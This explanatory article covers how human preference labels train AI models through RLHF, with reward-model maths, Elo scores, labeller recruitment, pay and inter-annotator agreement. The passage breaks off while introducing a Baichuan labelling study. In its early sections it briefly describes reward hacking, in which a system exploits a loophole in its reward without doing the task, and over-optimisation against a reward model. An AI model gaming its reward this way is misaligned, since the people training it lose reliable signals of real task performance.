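# Crowdworkers and trained contractors as labellers of preference data for AI training

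## How human preference labels are used to train AI models

A preference label records which of two AI model outputs a person judged better, or that the person judged them equal. Companies that build chatbots collect tens of thousands of these labels and train models on them, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some labellers pick up small paid tasks on an open website, some work for months on one project under detailed instructions, and some are professionals paid for their knowledge of a subject. These groups sometimes judge differently, and a model trained on one group's labels may behave differently from a model trained on another's.

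RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number computed from its behaviour using a designer's formula. That works for a game with a clear winner. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success is hard to define for many other tasks, and that a poorly chosen formula leads to reward hacking, in which the system finds a loophole that earns a high reward without doing the task. RLHF replaces the formula with human judgement. The survey traces the idea of learning from pairwise preferences to two research groups that arrived at it independently in 2011, though the name RLHF appeared roughly a decade later.

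The release of ChatGPT made the method famous. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its first long training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks of whether, for example, a mathematical answer is right. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, as with the style of an answer. AI models now supply some preference labels too, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, still lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers on outside platforms.

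### One comparison, from prompt to policy

The usual textbook example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. They started with GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives, and fine-tuned it on about 13,000 prompts with answers that labellers had written. The fine-tuned model could respond to requests reasonably well, so labellers could start comparing its answers.

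One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. The model can produce many different answers because it picks each word partly at random. Suppose answer A lists five concrete steps, answer B repeats the same encouragement five times, and a labeller who reads both picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one preference label. The label shows only that the labeller preferred A to B. Both answers may be poor, but Lambert points out that a model can still learn from such a pair.

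Projects differ in how they collect preferences. OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers at once, which is quick because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used live conversations, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The labeller wrote a message, chose between two replies and continued from the chosen one. Labellers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, so the differences in strength among those were lost before training. Other interfaces let labellers mark a tie.

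The reward model comes next. It is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels as well as possible. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

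If the two answers have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each answer has a positive strength p and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as exp(r) and dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r_A) gives the formula above.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty for each label, −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen answer one point higher and 1.31 when it scores the rejected answer one point higher, so confident mistakes are penalised most. If seven of ten labellers choose A from the same pair, the average penalty is lowest when the formula gives A a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points.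 The gap between two scores therefore reflects how labellers split rather than how much better A is. The reward model usually has to estimate such splits from similar pairs, because at OpenAI only one labeller judged most comparisons, for reasons of cost.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities. OpenAI set it so that answers written by its own labellers score zero on average.

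In the last step the language model itself changes. Engineers call it the policy at this stage. It answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If one leaves out an extra term that protects skills from the earlier training, OpenAI's procedure maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

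Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the model before this step. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty guards against over-optimisation, when the policy's reward-model score keeps rising but people judge its answers to be getting worse.

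For this step, OpenAI used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model scored every answer in place of a team of about 40 people, and any tastes it had learned from them affected those scores. Ouyang and colleagues write that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with "human values" in general.

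Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the process, as Bai and colleagues did about once a week. Other methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues see renewed interest in this approach for language models. These methods use the same kind of label, so it still matters who supplied it.

### Win rates and Elo scores

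Labellers usually also judge the finished model. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which they prefer the model's answer to another model's. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time.

Win rates get clumsy once there are many models, since every pair has its own. Researchers therefore often convert them to Elo scores, a scale that comes from chess. If D is the first model's Elo score minus the second's, then

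win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), or, turned round, D = 400 · log₁₀( win rate / (1 − win rate) )

For a win rate of 60%, the fraction is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, its logarithm is 0.176, and D is about 70 points. InstructGPT's 85% win rate gives about 300 points. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with powers of 10 instead of powers of e. Bai and colleagues give both conversions, though their formula needs the Elo difference subtracted in the opposite order. They put one point of reward-model score at roughly 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10.

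The best-known scores of this kind come from a public website. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents it as an open platform that ranks language models by crowd votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes. The site first used Elo's own method and later changed to a rescaled Bradley-Terry score fitted to all the votes together, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. A plain average of win rates would overrate a model that happened to meet weak opponents, but this score accounts for the strength of each opponent. The fitted score requires a chain of comparisons that connects every model to every other, directly or through other models.

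An Elo score has no natural zero, so readers can interpret a score of 1,200 only if they know which other models were on the scale and who judged them.

### Crowdworkers, contractors, experts and users

A crowdworker finds work on an open online platform, usually earns a fee per task and gets little supervision. A trained contractor joins a particular project after screening, works from detailed instructions and receives corrections over time. A domain expert, such as a physician who labels medical answers, has professional knowledge of the subject but may have no training in labelling. A pool is a group of labellers who were recruited, instructed and supervised in the same way.

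Unpaid users differ from other labellers in that nobody recruits them for the task. They vote on Chatbot Arena, or they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down while using a chatbot for something else. OpenAI used such clicks from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal in an April 2025 update. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats on which users gave feedback among the data that may go into training. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer, so it is not strictly a preference label, though it can serve a similar purpose.

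Companies do not use the terms "crowdworker" and "contractor" consistently. OpenAI's 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 refers to "human trainers". Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions vendors and "experienced professionals" who create training data, but does not give the number who compare answers.

The larger problem is that each term combines four things that can vary separately: the hiring channel (the website or firm through which the labeller came), screening (whether anyone tested the labeller beforehand), training (both instructions and later corrections), and knowledge of the subject. "Crowdworker" mainly describes the hiring channel and "domain expert" describes knowledge, so one person can be both. For example, a nurse might label medical answers on a task website.

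The terms "contractor" and "crowdworker" overlap in the two projects above. Ouyang and colleagues call their labellers contractors and found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data company Scale AI. Bai and colleagues call theirs crowdworkers and found them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, and also Upwork. The terms are not legally distinct either, since Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* makes every worker on the site an independent contractor. OpenAI screened its main team with a test and wrote detailed instructions for each task, while Anthropic spot-checked workers' writing and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The term "contractor" also covers a second group of OpenAI labellers, who came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test.

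When experts and crowdworkers disagree in a study, the cause could be a difference in knowledge, but it could just as well be that one group had instructions the other lacked. Instructions also reflect the employer's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues count themselves among the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, because they wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a chat room they shared with the labellers.

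### Noise and bias, absolute and relative results

Noise is error that favours no kind of output, such as a misclick or a tired guess. Averaging several people's labels for the same comparison reduces it. Bias is a systematic preference for some feature of an output, such as length, and averaging within the pool does not remove it because the labellers share it. Whether a bias is a fault depends on what the labels are for. If a product's users want long answers, labellers who prefer them may serve those users well.

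Suppose models M and N are each compared many times with the same older model. A careful pool of labellers prefers M to the older model 80% of the time and N 70% of the time. A second pool has the same taste but rushes, and each labeller clicks without reading on a random fifth of the comparisons. Half of those clicks are right by luck, so the win rates become 74% and 66%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would measure the 74% more precisely but would not recover the 80%. Using three labellers per comparison and taking the majority vote would raise the figures to about 78% and 69%.

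Now suppose the labellers in the second pool read everything but favour longer answers. On one in five comparisons, the same ones for every labeller, they choose the longer answer regardless of its content. M writes shorter answers than the older model, so it loses all of these comparisons and wins 80% of the rest, or 64% overall. N writes longer answers than the older model, so it wins all of these comparisons and 70% of the rest, or 76% overall. A majority vote among three or thirty labellers from this pool gives the same percentages.

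| Pool | M's win rate | N's win rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 70% | M |
| Hurried (noise) | 74% | 66% | M |
| Fond of length (bias) | 64% | 76% | N |

The percentages are absolute results, meaning the value a pool gives a model, such as a win rate, an Elo score or a mean rating. The last column shows the relative result, the order in which the pool ranks the models. This simple kind of noise changed the absolute results but not the order. It did narrow the gap between M and N from about 94 Elo points to 66, and with few comparisons, a narrower gap makes it more likely that the models will be ranked in the wrong order by chance. The bias reversed the order because M and N differed in length, the feature that the pool favoured. If M and N had written at the same length, the same bias would have moved both win rates in the same direction and M would have stayed ahead.

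The causes are harder to separate in real data. Bai and colleagues noticed that the Elo scores of their early models were closer together than those of similar models in a previous Anthropic study. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models chose their words, but said the mix of crowdworkers might also have changed, or the workers might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models.

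## How labelling pools are recruited, screened and supervised

Two employers can hire from the same website and end up with pools that label differently, because one tests and corrects its workers and the other mostly leaves them alone. An employer has to decide where to recruit, whom to accept, what to tell workers, how to pay them, how to check their work and whom to drop. Most of these decisions involve a trade-off between speed and care, and several also make labellers more alike without always making them better at labelling.

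### From recruitment to removal

An open website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk can supply many workers quickly, but the employer knows little about them. For its 2022 project, Anthropic tried the site's general and international workforce but settled on US workers with the site's "master" qualification. Spot checks had found the wider workforce's work considerably worse, though Anthropic did not study the difference systematically. A labelling firm recruits and manages people for a fee, which saves the researchers work but puts managers between them and the labellers.

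Many employers then set a qualification test, in which candidates label examples that the researchers have already labelled. The test delays the start of the project, but it removes people who rush or misread the task and makes the pool more uniform.

Instructions change which answer a labeller rates as better. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. The same labeller could therefore prefer one of two answers during training and the other during evaluation, even if their opinion of both answers stayed the same.

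The method of pay most directly affects how fast labellers work. A labeller who earns 50 cents a comparison makes $10 an hour at three minutes each and $20 at ninety seconds, so pay by the task rewards rushing unless somebody checks the work. Hourly pay removes that reward, but the employer then has to watch for slow work. Anthropic used both methods. Its researchers found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The two websites also attract different people, so pay may explain only part of the difference.

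An employer can check the work by hiding questions with known answers among the real ones, or by giving the same question to several labellers and comparing their choices. Repeating questions requires extra labels. If 5% of questions go to five people each and the rest go to one, 1,000 questions require 1,200 labels. The employer can use the results to correct labellers who have misunderstood something and drop those who don't improve. Correcting labellers makes their choices more uniform, but it takes up the researchers' time.

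### Freelancers and live collection

For an early OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues left most of the recruitment, screening and supervision of labellers to a contractor, Scale AI. The labellers picked the best of four continuations of a story, or the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post. The researchers supplied brief instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves.

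Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labellers, who worked through a large set of examples. Examples on which several of them agreed became benchmark items. Freelancers then received these items mixed in with the real work. Scale kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, used it to decide how often to send benchmark items, and removed freelancers who did badly on them.

Timing was the weak point, because the project collected many of its labels live. Freelancers judged answers from the current version of the model, and the researchers soon used their labels to train the next version of the reward model. In a live run, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

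Poor labellers are hard to spot quickly when the task has no clear right answers. Suppose a good labeller matches the benchmark 75% of the time and a poor one 60%. After 20 benchmark items their expected scores are 15 and 12, but chance typically shifts each score by about two, so the employer can't confidently tell them apart. After 200 items the expected scores are 150 and 120, and chance shifts them by only six or seven. But if one question in ten is a benchmark item, the poor labeller has answered 1,800 real questions by then. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the team might already have used some of that person's labels to train the reward model, and it often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

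The benchmark items came from the original model, so a freelancer could in principle tell them from real questions once the model's answers had changed. Scale also chose cases on which its trusted labellers agreed, which were probably easier than average, so a labeller could pass with a shortcut that worked on easy cases. The researchers suspected that some labellers mainly checked whether a summary copied its sentences from the source, and admitted that they had failed to detect this. An earlier version of the task had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which would have been even easier to game, because someone who enters 7 every time can look reliable if most scores are 7 or 8.

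The labellers couldn't stop a training run that was going wrong. A bug once reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated lowest. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

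### Batches, feedback and an hourly wage

A year later, several of the same researchers took over much of the supervision. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches, which gave them time to check the work before training on it. They recruited through Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge, and built their own labelling website.

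The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then discussed disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions for a larger group. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, the researchers immediately showed them which summary they had chosen and why. Labellers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers stayed on and were paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

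Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original Reddit post. This step deliberately slowed the work down, and it helped to expose ambiguous summaries because someone who has already read the post can fill in gaps without noticing them.

The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, starting with whether it captured the essence of the post. They gave no fixed rule for weighing these qualities, and labellers were expected to learn how to do so "through practice and feedback". Part of the standard therefore existed only in the researchers' corrections, and another employer using the same instructions might have trained labellers to judge summaries somewhat differently.

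Supervision continued after training. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared set, so the researchers could compare labellers and show them where they disagreed. The researchers ran a chat room, held office hours and sometimes spoke to individual labellers by video. They dismissed the weakest performers. To check whether standards drifted over time, they included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, an early use of anchor items, and found that preferences stayed fairly steady.

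By the end, labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The close contact may have helped, but the team had also moved from live collection to batches and from four summaries at a time to two. There is no way to tell from the project how much each change contributed.

When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers with lower agreement, the reward model did not improve. Those workers had already passed the training stage, however, so the result is weak evidence about an unscreened crowd.

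### Forty contractors and twenty prolific crowdworkers

Hiring labellers was harder for InstructGPT because its prompts covered far more than summaries and some were about sensitive subjects. OpenAI's screening had four parts. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several models' answers, and the researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but said it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

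The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written replies. The last part had no score, so the researchers used their judgement to make the final selection. They kept the team to about 40 people so they could stay in close touch with everyone.

Anthropic took a very different approach in the same year. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. Reading a few conversations to assess someone's writing was easier than checking their labels. The researchers also hoped that varied labels from a crowd would be as good value for money as a smaller, more intensively checked set.

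Anthropic looked up the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well joined a "select" group with its own Slack channel, where they could report problems. When they pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, which meant fewer tasks per hour, Anthropic raised the pay.

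Twenty people supplied 80% of Anthropic's early labels, an average of 4% each. That group was about half the size of OpenAI's contractor team, although a few heavy contributors may have dominated that team as well. The number of people who signed up for a job is a poor guide to how many people's preferences the data reflects, so an employer needs to know how many labels each person supplied.

Anthropic later found that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed less often than their counterparts in the OpenAI projects, which is unsurprising because Anthropic had not selected or trained its workers for agreement. Testing workers for one skill can also change the mix of people who remain, and Anthropic's screening may have done so. In a demographic survey, 18 of 115 general workers were 55 or older, but none of the 28 select workers was. These numbers are small, and nothing suggests that Anthropic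 chose people by age.

### A managed firm with a 90% threshold

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University used the strictest of these arrangements for *BeaverTails*. They asked labellers to judge whether answers to provocative questions were harmful, then rank the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. They left recruitment and daily management to AIJet Data, a professional labelling firm, and agreed to pay above the usual market price for better-qualified people.

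AIJet started with about 200 candidates and kept 70. To pass, a candidate had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90% of a test. The labellers worked eight-hour weekdays for an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times the Beijing minimum wage.

AIJet's reviewers then checked every item in each batch of labels, and the researchers checked a sample of at least 10%. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample, and a rejection required two researchers. This rule catches bad batches more reliably than borderline ones. With a sample of 100 items, a batch with a true agreement rate of 80% will pass less than 1% of the time, but a batch at 88% will pass about a third of the time.

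For the first two weeks the researchers rejected everything, and AIJet urgently asked for meetings. Much of the trouble came from the question, because labellers and researchers disagreed about whether a factual mistake made an answer harmful and how an AI model should discuss subjects such as gun control. The researchers then split the job into two stages. Labellers first checked each answer against 14 specific types of harm, then ranked the answers. Over two months, agreement in the inspections rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

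Ji and colleagues gave the new format much of the credit for the final agreement rate, because a series of yes-or-no questions made their intentions easier to understand. The 90% entry test was not enough on its own, since labellers who had passed it were still producing batches that the researchers rejected.

The related Safe RLHF project used the same screening and acceptance thresholds. Its researchers considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork but chose a local firm because they could meet its staff and hold it to a contract. But Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their labellers had similar cultural backgrounds, and they planned to recruit from Mechanical Turk and Upwork in future to get a wider range of people.

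### What agreement with researchers selects for

When a candidate fails a test of agreement, the score does not show whether the cause was carelessness or different tastes.

Suppose the researchers prefer short answers and screen candidates with a test of 40 comparisons. In 30 of them, one answer is clearly better, and the candidates, who are all equally careful, each pick it 90% of the time. In the other 10, the answers differ only in length. Half of the candidates share the researchers' preference and agree with them on 90% of these, while the other half prefer long answers and agree on only 10%. With a pass mark of 75%, nearly everyone who prefers short answers passes, but only about one in five of the others does. As a result, more than four-fifths of the pool prefers short answers.

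Feedback has a similar effect, since it teaches the remaining minority to choose as the researchers would. Later checks are unlikely to reveal the problem if the same researchers supply the answers. The agreement rate will look excellent, but the employer will have reduced noise while adding a bias, in the previous section's terms.

The *BeaverTails* guidelines show how specific a research team's views can be. Labellers were to treat a strong opinion on a controversial political subject as unsafe, but a false account of what happened on 6 January 2021 as safe, on the grounds that the mistake did not concern safety, law or morality. Reasonable people could dispute either rule, but a labeller who departed from one would lower the agreement rate and put the batch at risk. Ji and colleagues did not demand 100% agreement, partly because doing so might bring in more of the research team's own biases.

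Selecting labellers this way makes sense when the goal is to match the researchers' judgement. Stiennon and colleagues defined their goal as summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired labellers because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. A labeller who shared their taste was therefore doing the job correctly. The case is weaker for a chatbot that serves the public, because the test may remove people who judge as many users would. OpenAI found that labellers who had not taken its screening test also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is some reassurance, but they came from the same vendors as the screened team.

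An employer who mainly wants careful labellers can test them on questions with defensible answers, such as whether a summary contains a false statement, and leave out comparisons that depend on taste. Anthropic's writing test avoided selecting directly for the researchers' preferences, but it did not show that good writers are careful judges.

### Specialists, pay and working conditions today

Companies such as OpenAI now pay specialists for some of their training data, while platform workers still supply preference labels to Anthropic. Job titles are a poor guide to how far hiring has changed. For example, Ji and colleagues describe their rankings as "expert comparison data" in one place and call the people who made them crowdworkers in another. These workers had commercial labelling experience and had passed a college English test. Neither requires professional knowledge of crime, drugs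 or self-harm, three of the subjects they had to judge.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, provides some of the more detailed evidence on working conditions. It draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 longer interviews. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

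The hourly wage leaves out time spent waiting. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week earns about $13.60 per hour at the computer, or about $11.80 with eight unpaid hours.

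These figures need some caution. The union campaigns on behalf of such workers, and even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey also covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results, so it does not give a wage for preference labelling. It is still a useful check on companies' descriptions of their own hiring, because it records what workers say happens after they are hired.

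Many survey respondents receive an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The Communications Workers of America also list unclear evaluation metrics among workers' complaints. The survey did not measure label accuracy, so the effect on training data can only be inferred.

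Time pressure could produce noise if hurried labellers click at random. It could also produce bias, because they may all rely on the same quick clue, such as an answer's length or confident tone. The labellers who apparently checked summaries for copied sentences in 2019 may also have been relying on a quick clue.

Labellers who don't know how the employer measures good work, but could lose access to tasks for failing, have a reason to guess which answer the checker would choose. If most labellers guess alike, their agreement rate will rise even though they are no longer reporting their own judgement. Explaining each mistake, as Stiennon and colleagues did during paid training, at least tells labellers what the employer wants. But it takes up paid hours, which employers who set tight time limits have already chosen to save on.

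## How consistent labellers are with each other and with themselves

Preference labels rarely have a right answer to check them against, so employers and researchers usually judge a pool of labellers by how often its members agree. An agreement rate of 73% may be good or poor, depending on how many options the labellers had, how similar the two answers were and whose choices were compared.

### Measuring agreement

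The simplest measure is the agreement rate, or raw agreement, which is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. But two labellers who guess without reading the answers will still agree on some items, and on about half of them if there are two options that each labeller picks equally often.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this lucky agreement:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

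Suppose two labellers judge 100 pairs of answers, choosing A or B each time, and then mark 100 single answers as harmful or harmless.

| | Better answer (A or B) | Harmful or harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A / both say harmful | 40 | 5 |
| Both choose B / both say harmless | 35 | 85 |
| Only the first chooses A / says harmful | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second chooses A / says harmful | 15 | 5 |
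| Raw agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On the harm task, the two labellers each call 10 of the 100 answers harmful, so chance alone gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore lower than on the other task, even though raw agreement is higher (90% compared with 75%). Of the 15 answers that at least one labeller called harmful, both labellers called only five harmful.

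For ratings on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences between ratings more heavily than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and shuffled. It works with any number of labellers and allows missing labels, so it suits projects where each person sees only some of the items.

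The intraclass correlation (ICC) for numerical ratings is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the answers being rated. If differences between answers contribute a variance of 2, differences in the labellers' generosity contribute 1 and everything else contributes 3, the ICC is 2/(2 + 1 + 3), or about 0.33. A low ICC can mean that labellers are erratic, but it can also mean that the answers were all about equally good.

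### Agreement with others, with researchers and with oneself

Agreement between labellers shows how much they share a standard, which may not be their employer's. Comparing their labels with researchers' labels shows how well they reproduce the employer's judgement, though disagreement among the researchers limits how high this agreement can be.

Neither rate reveals why two people differ. For that, a researcher has to give the same person the same item twice. Suppose one labeller always prefers the shorter answer and another always prefers the longer one. Each agrees with themselves every time, and they never agree with each other, so the disagreement is purely one of taste. If instead both labellers contradict their own earlier choices about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is probably noise. (Labellers may remember what they chose the first time, which makes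 them look steadier than they are.)

Few projects have collected the data needed to measure how consistent labellers are with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

### Agreement rates in the early projects

The projects in the previous section published agreement rates that people often quote side by side. The last column below uses the kappa formula to correct these rates for chance agreement, but the correction is only rough because it assumes that all the options were equally popular.

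| Project and task | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, story continuations | Labellers with each other | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | Labellers with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, training team | Labellers with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
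| InstructGPT, held-out group | Labellers with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022, conversations | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

These agreement rates don't give a reliable ranking, most obviously because labellers had different numbers of options. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 61–62% of the time on the 2019 tasks, where they had four options, and 73% of the time on the 2020 summaries, where they had two. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures are about 0.48 and 0.46.

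The difficulty of the pairs matters about as much. In the 2020 project, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries from the same trained model, and the easiest were a model's summary and a human-written one. The researchers' agreement with each other rose from 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and to 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Choosing different pairs can therefore change a project's agreement rate by 15 points. Anthropic's workers often chose between two replies from one model, which is probably closer in difficulty to the hardest pairs.

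The agreement rate also depends on how ties are treated. The 2020 team left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent, which removes many of the close ones.

Anthropic's 63% also measures something different from the figures above it, because it is how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers rather than with each other. The nearest equivalent from OpenAI's 2020 project is labellers' agreement with researchers, which was about 73% across the training data and 77% on the subset that the researchers had labelled most heavily. Careless crowdworkers may explain some of this gap of at least ten points, but only OpenAI had trained its labellers to agree with the researchers.

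The two InstructGPT figures make a better comparison because one company collected both. Unexpectedly, the unscreened held-out labellers, who supplied none of the training data, agreed with each other more often than the screened team did. Screening may have had no effect on agreement, or the two groups may have judged different material. The training team ranked up to nine answers at a time, some of them presumably very close in quality, while the held-out group compared finished models that differed a good deal.

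### From agreement to error rates

If one assumes that every comparison has a right answer and that labellers make mistakes independently, an agreement rate can be turned into an error rate. Two labellers who each err 16% of the time agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.73

Two people who are each right 84% of the time would therefore agree with each other 73% of the time, which is the familiar agreement rate. By the same rough reasoning, if Anthropic's researchers also erred 16% of the time, their 63% agreement with crowdworkers would mean that the crowdworkers erred about 31% of the time. "Error" here includes every case in which a worker had a different idea of helpfulness.

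Independent mistakes partly cancel when several people vote. With three labellers who each err 25% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

Five such labellers would be right about 90% of the time.

OpenAI's 2020 project allows a rough check of this arithmetic. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which suggests that they erred 16% of the time. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, which puts the labellers' error rate at about 18%. A majority of three such labellers should then agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, and the team found that it did so 77% of the time.

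The match is encouraging, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that labellers and researchers share, because such a bias raises all of these rates together. Suppose two labellers normally err 16% of the time, but on a quarter of the pairs both take the same shortcut of picking whichever summary copies more from the source. They agree on all of those pairs and on 73% of the rest, so their agreement rate rises to 80%. If the shortcut leads to the better summary only half the time, each labeller's accuracy falls from 84% to about 76%. A majority vote of three such labellers would be right 93% of the time without the shortcut, but only 82% of the time if all three use it.

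In OpenAI's 2019 project, the labellers may have judged summaries by a standard of their own. If labellers differ from researchers only in being noisier, they should agree least with each other and somewhat more with the researchers, who should agree most among themselves. The rates on the story task fit this pattern, at 38%, 44% and 62% respectively. On the summary task, however, the labellers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers only 38% of the time, as one would expect if they shared a different standard. This fits the researchers' suspicion that some labellers were mainly checking for copied sentences. The evidence is weak, because the 38% comes from 100 questions and has a margin of five points either way.

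Mistakes can also cluster on hard items. If all labellers are right on the same half of the pairs and guess at random on the rest, each is right 75% of the time, and so is the majority vote of three labellers, or of thirty. Extra votes don't help because the hard pairs contain nothing the labellers can use to tell which response is better.

### Trained labellers and the general public

Giving two groups the same items is a better way to test whether training makes labellers more consistent than comparing rates from separate projects, which can't settle the question. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a small test of this kind with the Chinese company Baichuan AI. One group consisted of highly educated in-house labellers who had been through several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers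 to questions on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and other subjects, and could call a pair equal.

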